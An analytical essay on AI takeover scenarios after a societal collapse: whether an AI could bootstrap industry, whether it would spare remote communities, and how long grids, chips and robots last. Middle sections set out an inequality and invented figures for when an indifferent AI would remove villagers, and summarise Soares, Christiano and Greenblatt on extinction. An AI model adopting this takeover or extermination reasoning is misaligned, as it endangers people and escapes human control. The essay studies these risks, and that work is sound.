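Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could start with much more than scrap. On their book's companion website, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* responds to the view that taking over the world requires a civilization. It argues in part that an AI can copy itself as fast as it finds computers, whereas a human worker takes decades to raise and train. It estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025.

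The rest of the answer is a bootstrapping argument, meaning that each stage builds the tools for the next. An AI could use our supply chain instead of inventing its own. It could take control of industrial machines, use existing robots to build factories for better ones, and use DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from people. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilization. They think a superintelligence would do this more easily, especially if it started with our industry.

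The argument is persuasive if an AI takes control while industry is still running. It is much weaker if the AI has just caused a collapse, because a factory without power, deliveries or staff is of little use.

The comparison with early humans also leaves out that people on the savannah could already feed, heal and reproduce themselves with what grew around them. In terms of the replacement condition, their product was above one from the start, so they could take many thousands of years to develop the rest. Lee makes the related point that a cut finger heals and that nobody knows how to get anything similar from ordinary manufacturing. Robots that wear out in a few years would have far less time to learn.

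### Biological and molecular machines

An AI might be able to start again from one laboratory if it had machines that could copy themselves from plants, air and soil, as living things do. Such machines would not need mines, chip factories or roads. But no one has designed a molecular machine that copies itself from raw materials, or grown a living device that could run a general AI.

This possibility has nevertheless been central to the fear of AI. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* says that Yudkowsky's account depends largely on nanotechnology, meaning microscopic robots that reproduce and arrange matter atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler designed such machines using diamond-like materials. A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay recalled, without giving a source, that Drexler's systems would contain about 10<sup>15</sup>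 atoms and tolerate very few errors, whereas experiments had been stuck since the 1990s at error rates above 80% per atom. He thought biology was a much more likely route.

The defender's version of that route was to grow brain-like computers in vats from widely available materials, with robots to tend them. He argued that this must be possible because brains exist. Another forum participant suggested large biological robots. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, so with enough food, a gram of creatures growing at that rate could become about a tonne in 20 to 60 days. The creatures would then merge and change shape, roughly as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, into something big enough to build factories. Living cells and insects are evidence that matter can organise itself in these ways, but not that an AI could redesign them to think or to build. The flies would also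 need a great deal of food.

Cotra would not give the biological route a very low probability. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence she describes something like bacteria that replicate within hours, but as a possible end point of a long period of growth. Lee agrees that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way, though he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in several ways, but nobody is close to making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

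The timing of the research would also matter. Cotra's version needs laboratories, supplies and people, so an AI would have to do most of the work before a collapse. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers map out detailed engineering routes to technologies such as nanotechnology, then ask how much sooner they would arrive with many AIs working at human speed, or a hundred times faster. Faster thinking would shorten the design work much more than the experiments, since cell cultures would still take as long to grow.

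## Whether an AI that keeps running would leave remote communities alone

Suppose an AI keeps running after a collapse, and a self-sufficient community a few hundred kilometres away has come through the famine and disease. The community's continued survival then depends partly on whether the AI has a reason to attack it, and partly on what the AI's industry does to the land, water and air.

### The case for neglect

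An AI might leave scattered people without technology alone because they are hard to find and not worth the trouble. In the forum discussion of AI preppers, one participant thought bunkers would fail, but that a hut deep in a forest might work for some time if it were far from any city, had no electricity and stood on land with nothing worth mining. An AI would probably not bother to look for a few people who showed no sign of using technology. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) similarly recommends being harmless, living away from ores and rare metals, or buying a good boat, since an AI would probably turn to the ocean last for materials.

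But a self-sufficient community would need more people than that, as well as fields and probably animals. These are easy to see from the air. The survivalists' farm also has solar panels, which an AI rebuilding from scrap would be looking for.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brennan-Marquez argues that neglect is common in nature, where species with conflicting aims mostly end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish rather than exterminate them, and ignore plankton. He doesn't expect greater ability to change this, because whatever makes it easier for an AI to wipe people out also makes it easier to avoid them or work with them.

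The problem with this argument is that most of the species people ignore live where there are no people, so the two don't come into conflict. Species on land that people want have done much worse, as Brennan-Marquez concedes about rainforest plants and animals. The comparison between a remote community and plankton would hold only while the AI had no use for the community's land.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a hopeful conclusion by a different route. In the bleakest version of his model, nobody can punish the AI, and it has one chance to take what people make. People first choose whether to produce a surplus or only enough to live on. If they produce a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough to live on, the AI gains so little by stealing that it would do better to use its energy, computing power and attention elsewhere. It then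 either ignores them or pays them in advance to produce more. It pays if

β ≥ *I* / *E*,

where *E* is what trade is worth to the AI, *I* is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after a delay. If trade were worth 10 units and ignoring people 8, the AI would pay as long as waiting cost it no more than a fifth of the value. Thompson finds that the worst outcome needs three things at once: people can't impose sanctions, they can't flee to a rival AI, and the AI is short-sighted.

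The model supports the view that an AI would leave subsistence communities alone, but only in the sense that they would not be worth robbing. The AI in Thompson's model wants zinc that people have to produce, so they can withhold it by not working. They can't withhold a river or a field that way. In another version of the model, a patient AI limits its pollution because pollution would reduce what people produce for it. A community that produces nothing for the AI would not have that protection.

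### The choice as an inequality

A commenter on *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* doubted that being harmless would be enough. People would have to be valuable, or at least cost more to kill than the resources they would divert from the AI's goals. If the danger they pose is included, an AI that cares nothing for people would remove a community when

*p* × *L* + *V* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that the community will one day harm the AI, *L* is how much the AI would lose if it did, *V* is the value of the community's land and materials to the AI, and *C* is how much the AI would give up to remove the community, including the resources used to find the people and kill them or drive them away, and the value of whatever else the machines could have done in that time.

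Each term changes as the AI's industry grows. *C* falls, because an AI with factories and drones can search a mountain range much more easily than one with a few dozen robots. *V* probably starts small and consists mainly of panels, batteries and tools. It rises when the AI runs short of convenient sites and the land itself becomes useful to it. The danger from sabotage is greatest at the start, when one person with a hammer might destroy a large part of what the AI has. Later the AI has more equipment, but farmers could reach only a tiny part of it.

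Some invented figures show how this might work. An AI with 100 robots would need 20 of them for 50 days to find and remove a village, so *C* is 1,000 robot-days. The village's equipment is worth 300 robot-days to the AI. There is also a 1% chance that the villagers will find and wreck an outpost worth 20,000, so removing them would prevent an expected loss of 200. The total benefit of 500 is less than 1,000, so the AI leaves them alone.

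Many years later, the AI has a million robots, and its drones already patrol the region. Removing the village now takes 50 units of resources, and the risk of sabotage adds only 10. In this example, the AI still leaves the villagers alone if it has no use for the valley. If it wants the valley for a power station and values the site at 1,000 units, it removes them, because the site is worth far more to it than the resources it would use.

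### Survivors as a threat

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares doubts that an AI indifferent to people would leave them alone. One of his reasons is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The survivors might be helpless against the first AI, but the second could be a real rival to it.

In the inequality, this is a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Suppose a rival would set the AI in the last example back a billion robot-days, or about three years' work for its million robots. A one-in-ten-million chance that the villagers' descendants would build such a rival adds 100 robot-days to the left-hand side. That is twice the work needed to remove the villagers, so the AI would gain by removing them even if it had no use for their valley.

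The argument is strong for a surviving country with engineers and chip factories, but much weaker for a few hundred farmers, who would need large amounts of chips and electricity to train a dangerous AI. Rebuilding that industry would probably take them generations. Power stations and factories are also hard to hide, so the AI could watch for signs of industry and act only if it saw some.

Soares expects killing people to be easier than watching them, because clever people would try to get around the surveillance. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that even several superintelligent police for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. An occasional flight over a valley might be enough to monitor the farmers there. But if killing them also took little effort, an AI that planned for thousands of years might prefer to do that once rather than keep watching.

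### Losing the habitat

An AI might also kill people without deciding to, because people could not live in most of the conditions that would suit machines. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI risk question-and-answer site AISafety.info, makes this argument in response to a forecaster who thought it incredibly difficult to kill nearly everyone. The article grants that an AI might ignore remote people, at least until they began to rebuild civilization. But an AI in uncontested control of the world could double its industry repeatedly, much faster than people ever have. It might cover the ground with data centres, power plants and factories, or warm the planet with their waste heat. It might even cool its surroundings almost to absolute zero, because some computing is more efficient in the cold.

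Critch and Tsimerman describe a slower version of this scenario in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots take over most work and become the main customers of the economy. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to machines rises to levels that poison people. Machines kill the people who resist violently, as if they were pests, and most of the rest starve within a few years after farming stops worldwide. A community that grew its own food would be safe from rising food prices, but it could still lose its fields or its clean water.

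*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the fear that an AI could capture all the sun's light and leave none for the Earth. Soares makes the same point, and adds that living things are a source of fuel. He estimates from memory that burning everything on a square metre of land would release about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to it in a day, but warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years.

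If he is right, burning a forest would give the AI only about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it. The land would be much more valuable, since panels on it could produce power for decades. Soares replies that an AI can use both the forest and the sun, as long as the forest yields more energy than harvesting it uses. That is true, but this condition also means that remoteness would protect communities for longer against an AI looking for fuel than against one that wants the land or the sunlight.

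### How much growth would overheat the Earth

Waste heat is the easiest side effect to calculate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20.5 terawatts. The paper's figures for sunlight imply that the Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts. Today's waste heat is therefore less than 0.02% of absorbed sunlight, and its effect on global temperature is negligible.

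A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction *x* of absorbed sunlight, their simple model gives a warming of

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *x*)^(1/4) − 1],

where *T*₀ is the present average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin or 15 °C. Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight after about six doublings of energy use, which warms the surface by about 0.7 °C. It reaches 10% after slightly more than nine doublings, with a warming of about 7 °C. (Using 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, gives 0.6 °C and 6 °C.) These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which would probably make the warming worse.

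The table applies the model to whole doublings and compares the results with thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research.

| Doublings of today's energy use | Power (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Threshold nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,300 | 1.1% | 0.8 °C | none |
| 9 | 10,500 | 8.7% | 6 °C | possible collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 21,000 | 17% | 12 °C | heat too great for people in large parts of the world |
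| 12 | 84,000 | 69% | 41 °C | the planet may start to lose its water |

For the first six doublings, waste heat would do less harm than greenhouse gases already have. Over the next six, the Earth would go from slightly warmer to uninhabitable. A community might therefore see little change for most of the AI's growth and then have only a few doublings to adapt.

The time nine doublings take depends on the growth rate. At 2% a year, roughly the average since 1800, energy use doubles every 35 years, so nine doublings would take a little over three centuries. If an AI's industry doubled its energy use every year, they would take nine years. But after a collapse, the AI might start from far below today's level. An outpost using 20 kilowatts would need about 30 doublings to reach the world's present energy use, and 39 to warm the surface by 6 °C. At one doubling every 17 months, as in the earlier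 example of a growing robot population, 39 doublings would take about 55 years.

All this assumes that the AI keeps growing on Earth and gets its energy from fuel or nuclear reactions. Coal, oil and gas could not supply thousands of terawatts for long, so it would need nuclear power on a vast scale. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls waste heat a hard limit that efficiency can't bypass. Greater efficiency would still let the AI do more computing for the same heat, and the limit doesn't apply to machines it builds in space. The AI might also stop growing long before the oceans boiled, because its chips need cooling.

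If the AI ran on solar power, a community would probably lose its fields to panels before it had to worry about the heat. The ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on it, so Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most about 30% as much heat as nuclear power for the same output. Real panels would add more, because they turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity and so would have to darken much more ground. Even if clouds and air blocked no sunlight, ordinary panels producing 10,500 terawatts would cover about 30% of the Earth's surface, roughly the area of all the land.

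### What it would cost to spare people

The discussion so far assumes that the AI cares nothing for people. If it cared even slightly, it might limit its growth enough to keep them alive, provided that this took few resources. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have, and that keeping the Earth liveable might delay its expansion into space by about a month. He agrees that the by-products of rapid industrial growth could kill many people, and finds this more plausible than deaths from an AI enclosing the sun. But he thinks even a faint preference about people, for or against, would outweigh such small gains.

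Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks sparing people would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He gives three cases in which a small motive to spare them would fail: the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs that won't slow down, or never get round to such a minor task. He guesses there is about a 70% chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at about 15%. A commenter on the notes thought there was only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little.

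*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives some reason to expect an AI to have mixed motives. It argues that having many values helps an intelligence stay adaptable in an unpredictable world, and it disputes the common picture of an intelligent agent with a single overriding goal. An AI with many values might have some regard for people. That would not guarantee much protection, since humans also have many values and have still cleared large areas of rainforest.

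Soares replied to Christiano that his own post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubts that this would save actual people, because the AI might replace them with a version it liked better. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is a war between AIs, in which a few days' lead could decide which AI gets most of the resources, but Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long fight.

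These estimates compare the Earth with everything an AI might reach in space, so they have little bearing on an AI confined to Earth. Such an AI would still give up very little by leaving a community its land, since a valley of 100 square kilometres is less than a millionth of the world's land area. Preserving the valley's climate would mean giving up much more, because the AI can't keep the planet's waste heat out of one valley. To hold the warming below 1 °C, it would have to limit energy use to around 64 times the world's present level, even if it could otherwise use much more.

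An AI that spared people might still not leave their community intact. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little regard for humans might destroy the biosphere and keep people alive in a shelter. People in the shelter would depend on the AI for food and air.

### Everyone or no one

In the prepper discussion, one participant said there is little point in preparing to be a survivor, because in most AI scenarios either everyone lives or everyone dies. Levin defends a similar view against Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He argues that people who saw their world being destroyed would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects defences to fail all at once, just as a hospital system keeps deaths low in a pandemic until it is overwhelmed and deaths soar. He compares an AI takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents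 kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill only half the passengers.

Levin gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, 8% to the death of between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to the death of less than 1%. A world where 99.9% die and the rest live freely doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, although it would have about eight million survivors. His airliner comparison is least convincing here, because passengers all crash together, whereas a village in the Andes and a city in Europe may face quite different dangers. His point about resistance also applies less to people who have no means of resisting and may not know that an AI is still running.

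The participant who suggested the forest hut gave a reason to expect some survivors even if the AI was far more intelligent than people. Developing a method that killed everyone, such as microscopic machines that all strike at once, would require slow experiments and take up computing time that the AI could use for other projects. The AI might therefore choose a quicker method that needed less computing time and killed most people but missed some.

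It seems plausible that an AI would leave remote communities alone in a first attack, particularly if it only wanted to stop people from interfering. Survivors there might then have decades before its industry reached them. But if it later wanted their land, it could remove them with machines it couldn't build at the time of the first attack.

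## Records of how long power, data centres and chips last without upkeep

An AI could threaten a remote valley decades after a collapse only if its equipment lasted that long. Some direct evidence shows how quickly such equipment fails. Large blackouts show what happens in the first hours, Microsoft left a sealed data centre on the seabed for two years, and operators of big computer clusters publish how often their machines break down. Estimates for longer periods have to be extrapolated.

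### The first day without a grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the official findings almost eleven months later. Its panel of 49 experts found no single cause. Broadly, the voltage rose too high, generators disconnected, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

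According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 2,000 megawatts of mostly solar and wind power disconnected from the grid in three steps between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Four seconds later, Spain had lost its main links to France and Morocco. Operators had to switch on Spain's shunt reactors, coils that could have lowered the voltage, by hand. They had connected about 58% of the coils' capacity by 12:32 and had no time to connect the rest.

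The staff were therefore too slow to save the grid, and faster automatic controls might have done better. But people were essential to restarting it. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, got its first substation working again at 12:43 with power from France, and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00 the next morning. Portugal recovered without a neighbour's help in about 12 hours, using black-start power stations, which can start without outside electricity. Some black-start units failed, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. After a worldwide collapse, no neighbouring grid would be supplying power, so an AI would have to restart the grid as Portugal did, with people or machines to operate the switches.

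The blackout doesn't show how long a healthy grid would run without staff. A few hours to a few days seems a reasonable guess, because automatic controls correct small imbalances from second to second, but somebody has to bring power stations on and off as demand changes through the day.

Most large data centres kept running on backup power during the blackout in Portugal and Spain. Amedeo Beck Peccoz, who works with ESpanix, which runs exchange points where Spanish internet networks connect, describes how they came close to running out of fuel in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (2025). Petrol stations had shut and traffic jams blocked the tankers, so generator tanks ran dry. Staff at a small data centre in Madrid took fuel from their own cars, and they had 20 minutes of fuel left when the power came back.

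Generators can also fail with fuel in the tank. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four large exchange points fell by 33% to 70% but never stopped. Hours into the blackout, the diesel generators at one major data centre began to fail, which disturbed internet routing around the world more than the blackout itself had. All this happened within a day, in countries that had police escorts, working water supplies and mechanics on call.

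Running only a small part of the site would make the diesel last longer, as it would a power station's coal. If a data centre had 20 generators and enough fuel to run them all for 48 hours, one generator could run for 40 days, provided it didn't break down. In Lebanon, where power cuts are chronic, the Internet Society says most of the country's internet infrastructure uses generators as its main source of electricity. This works for years, but only while someone delivers diesel.

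If cooling failed, chips at full power would have to slow down or switch off long before the generators ran out of fuel. A hall measuring 20 by 10 by 5 metres holds about 1.2 tonnes of air. One megawatt of heat would warm that air by about 0.8 °C a second if nothing else absorbed any of it. The walls, racks and water pipes would absorb some, so overheating would take minutes rather than seconds.

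### Driverless cars in a blackout

A machine with its own battery can still stop working in a blackout if it relies on people elsewhere. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and repairs were still going on two days later. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city had charged batteries and undamaged sensors, but many stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road.

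The cars could handle most of the junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes asked remote workers to confirm that a choice was safe, and the outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. An emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

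SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's December power outage. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, cites nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles in at least 63 cases, and one stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

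A system that rarely needs help can therefore still fail when many machines need it at once, as they would in a collapse. The Waymo case is weaker evidence that this limit is permanent. Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts, and a more capable AI might not have needed help. Stopping was also a reasonable precaution for cars on public roads, whereas an AI with nobody to protect could have its machines act on their best guess.

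### Two years on the seabed

In 2018 Microsoft lowered a steel tube full of servers to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, as part of a research programme called Project Natick. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, the company left 855 servers there for 25 months and eight days without anyone touching them, and six failed. Of 135 comparison servers in an ordinary data centre on land, eight failed. (Microsoft gives the number in the tube as 864.)

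The failure rate was 0.7% under water and 5.9% on land, a difference too large to be luck. Microsoft's team suspected two main reasons: the tube was filled with dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and no technicians were inside to knock components while replacing others. If they are right, some of the upkeep in data centres on land repairs damage caused by air and people.

This is good evidence against the claim, made in the dispute about rebuilding from scrap, that chips would stop working within weeks or months. But the servers had steady electricity from Orkney's grid, cold sea around them and staff monitoring them from the shore. They were also general-purpose machines, and racks of AI chips run much hotter.

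The test measured early breakdowns, but two years was also too short to show how equipment wears out. If the servers in the tube kept failing at the same low rate, they would last about 300 years on average, which is implausible for computers. Microsoft has since dropped the project. Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centre construction, told DCD that the project had worked but that she wasn't building undersea data centres anywhere.

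### How often AI chips fail

Failures are routine in the clusters that train AI. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 graphics chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes. If each failure involved one chip, the average chip would run for 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, between failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 chips that at best averaged 56.6 hours between failures, or about 19 years per chip by the same calculation.

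Neither figure is a lifespan, because a failure in these studies may only mean that a job stopped, and a restart or a new cable may fix it. Training is especially fragile because thousands of chips work on one task, so a fault in a few machines can halt all of them. A trained AI is easier to keep running because each copy needs only some of the chips, so the AI would lose copies gradually.

Some faults do need repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many cases had to go back to the supplier. At those rates, with no repairs, 22% to 46% of the equipment would be out of use after one year and 70% to 95% after five. These figures probably overstate the loss of chips, because a server with a dead fan or power supply may contain several good chips that a robot or a helper could move into another machine.

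*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from Delta, a large American research computer. It projects that bigger systems would need 5% to 20% more machines than the work requires, to cover for those out of service. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Nvidia's H100 chip goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. An AI relying on salvaged chips might therefore do better with older ones.

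The network between the chips seems to last longer. At Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, 0.051% of the switches that connect each rack had a serious error or crash in a month. Even if each of these faults disabled the switch permanently, 83% of the switches would remain after 30 years at that rate.

### How many chips would be left

The simplest way to estimate a shrinking stock is to assume that a chip is equally likely to fail in every year of its life. If an AI starts with *N*₀ chips whose mean life is *m* years, the number left after *t* years is

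*N* = *N*₀ × *e*^(−*t*/*m*).

The table assumes that the AI starts with 10 million chips and can't make more. It uses mean lives of 6 and 20 years, close to the two intervals worked out above. In the last column, the risk of failure is not constant but rises as chips wear out, so most fail at around the same age. Its formula is *N*₀ × *e*^(−(*t*/22.4)³), which also has a mean life of 20 years.

| Years without new chips | Mean life 6 years | Mean life 20 years | Mean life 20 years, with wear |
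|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 million | 6.1 million | 9.1 million |
| 30 | 67,000 | 2.2 million | 900,000 |
| 60 | 450 | 500,000 | none |
| 100 | about 1 | 67,000 | none |

If restarting chip-making took 30 years, an AI would have between 67,000 and 2.2 million chips left under these assumptions. If it took 300 years, the shortest time in the critic's range, the AI would have about three chips left, even under the constant-risk formula with a 20-year life. With a mean life of six years, starting with ten times as many chips would give the AI only another 14 years.

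So the result depends mostly on how long chips last, and the ages at which companies retire them are a poor guide to that. Microsoft says it would replace all the servers in a data centre without staff about every five years, and AI Impacts gives a similar figure of five to seven years. But companies often retire chips that still work, because new ones would earn more. If a building's power supply is limited and a new chip does three times as much work per watt, keeping the old chips means giving up two-thirds of the possible output. After a collapse there would be no new chips to buy, so an old one would be worth running until it failed.

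That doesn't prove chips would last 20 years. A company that replaces everything after five years doesn't see the failures that would have come in the tenth, such as solder joints cracked by repeated heating and cooling.

### From minutes to decades

The following timeline assumes that staff and deliveries stop on the same day and that no one makes repairs.

| Time | What probably fails | Basis |
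|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Trains, traffic lights and card payments once the grid is down; chips without backup cooling | Beck Peccoz for the first three; the heat calculation above |
| 2 to 4 hours | Mobile data, then mobile calls | Beck Peccoz |
| Hours to days | Backup generators, from faults or empty tanks | Hohlfeld; Beck Peccoz |
| Weeks | Generators running a small part of a site | Invented example above |
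| 2 years | Fewer than 1% of sealed servers, if they have power and cooling | DCD |
| 10 to 15 years | Many solar inverters and batteries | Typical working lives |
| 30 years | Between 78% and nearly all of the chips, if risk is constant | Chip-stock formula |

Disks also fail over these years, but an AI can protect its files by copying them. If each disk had a one-in-five chance of failing in a year, ten copies would all fail in the same year only about once in ten million years, provided the AI replaced lost copies. Solar panels age slowly. If they lost about half a percent of their output a year, they would still produce 86% of the original amount after 30 years, though storms and dirt would reduce that.

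Nobody has observed a modern country's grid and data centres shut down permanently. Only the failures in the first hours and the two years on the seabed were observed directly. Thousands of people worked to restore power throughout the blackout in Spain and Portugal, so it doesn't show what would happen in the second week of an outage without repairs.

### What could still run

Data centres with their own electricity supply would last longest. One beside a hydroelectric dam or a wind farm needs no fuel deliveries, although someone still has to clear debris from the dam's intakes and replace worn bearings. Microsoft considered putting undersea data centres next to offshore wind farms. William Chappell, one of its vice presidents, said that making data centres "reliable enough not to need human touch is a dream of ours". Such data centres would need no technicians on site, but they would still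 depend on factories for new servers.

Smaller AI systems could run in ordinary homes. An open model is a trained AI that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The memory it needs depends mainly on how many parameters it has, which are the values that training adjusts. Each parameter is often stored in four bits, or half a byte, to save space. At that size, a model with 20 billion parameters takes about 10 gigabytes. In 2025, OpenAI released open models with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion.

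A house with 15 solar panels would get about 1,050 watts on average, using the earlier figure of 70 watts per panel. The table compares this with the power used by computers built from graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory. Each card draws 300 watts, and the rest of each computer adds an estimated 150 watts.

| Parameters | Memory | Graphics cards | Power | Share of the household supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
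| 20 billion | 10 GB | 1 | 450 W | 43% |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | 3 | 1,050 W | 100% |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 17 | 5,700 W | 540% |

The solar panels of one house could easily run the smallest model, with a battery for the night. The largest, Kimi K2, would need the panels of five or six houses to run continuously. It could run on less power if it used ordinary computer memory and answered slowly, because it uses only about 3% of its parameters for each word or part of a word. Winter would be harder far from the equator, since panels may then produce only a fraction of their yearly average.

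These systems could not rebuild an industry. But if Byrnes is right that human-level AI will eventually run on a single gaming chip, many towns would still have suitable hardware after a collapse, even with the large data centres cut off.

But the copies would have trouble working together. Science Media Centre España points out that a phone mast with battery power can't carry a call unless the rest of the equipment along the route has electricity too. ESpanix had kept a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless on the day because every other phone was dead. One of its members still had a link between two of its sites, and staff messaged each other through a port meant for managing the routers. An AI could improvise like this, or use radio, but a copy in one house couldn't assume another copy was within reach.

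A self-sufficient community with a few solar panels could also run a small model and ask it about medicine or pump repairs, but the community would face the same shortage of replacement parts.

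## What robots can do in tests and in use

Without human help, an AI would need robots to move working chips out of a broken server or fit a salvaged inverter to a wall. In the dispute about rebuilding from scrap, the defender assumed that robots could repair one another, while the critic expected them to stop working within months. There are now enough measurements to check parts of both claims, though most come from warehouses, data centres and company demonstrations, where conditions are unlike those in a collapse.

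### Robots as workers

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) review 14 tasks. They count only robots that act without a person steering them or a script setting every movement, which excludes most of the robots now in factories.

Robots perform best at moving from place to place. Thousands of driverless trucks haul ore at remote mines with little human oversight, and drones inspect boilers and mine shafts. Some can also pick up and move goods in warehouses, where the owners can arrange the building to suit the robots. They perform worse as the work becomes more varied.

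| Task | Best result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed goods in a warehouse | Over 99% success | A person deals with the failures |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99%, at human speed (the maker's claim) | One job in one factory |
| Sorting parcels | About 95% over one hour | About four times slower than a worker |
| Opening a lock with a key, and similar tasks | About 52% on average | Key use about five times slower; no new locks tried |
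| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Nobody has tried the whole task | Tight space, poor view |
| Assembling furniture | Placing planks | A person drives the screws |

Repairs after a collapse would mostly resemble the bottom half of the table. They would take many steps, so small failure rates would add up. A robot that can't recover from mistakes and gets each step right 95% of the time would finish only 36% of 20-step repairs. It would finish 82% if it got each step right 99% of the time, and 98% at 99.9%. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again would do better.

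Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and jobs without much retraining. Few demonstrations test it. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider this less important because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person would do nearly seven hours of human work, while one ten times slower would do only two. A robot that has to stop and charge every two hours would do less.

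Reported success rates for household robots vary widely. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that humanoid robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the index, describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. Clark, in *Import AI 466*, relays a claim by the start-up Sunday that its robots folded 778 garments with a 99.1% success rate. Both figures could be right, since a robot can fold clothes very well and still fail at most of the other chores that an AI living on salvage would need done.

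### Robots in data centres

Data centres already use some robots. Fortune (2026) reports strong demand from AI firms for four-legged robots that patrol the sites, film them around the clock and alert the authorities to intruders. A person has to fix any problems these robots find.

Meta, the company behind Facebook, is testing robots that would do some of the repair work. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing an investigation by WIRED magazine, two robots with two arms each have been practising cabling at Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Another arm switches servers off and on, and machines in Ohio take out components and push them back into place. The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are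 racks of recent AI chips.

Meta's older inventory robots can have trouble at corners and over cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Staff complain about time lost to charging and have to move some machines between buildings by hand. These faults look easy to fix while engineers and suppliers are available. After a collapse, a robot that couldn't move between buildings might never reach spare parts stored in the next one.

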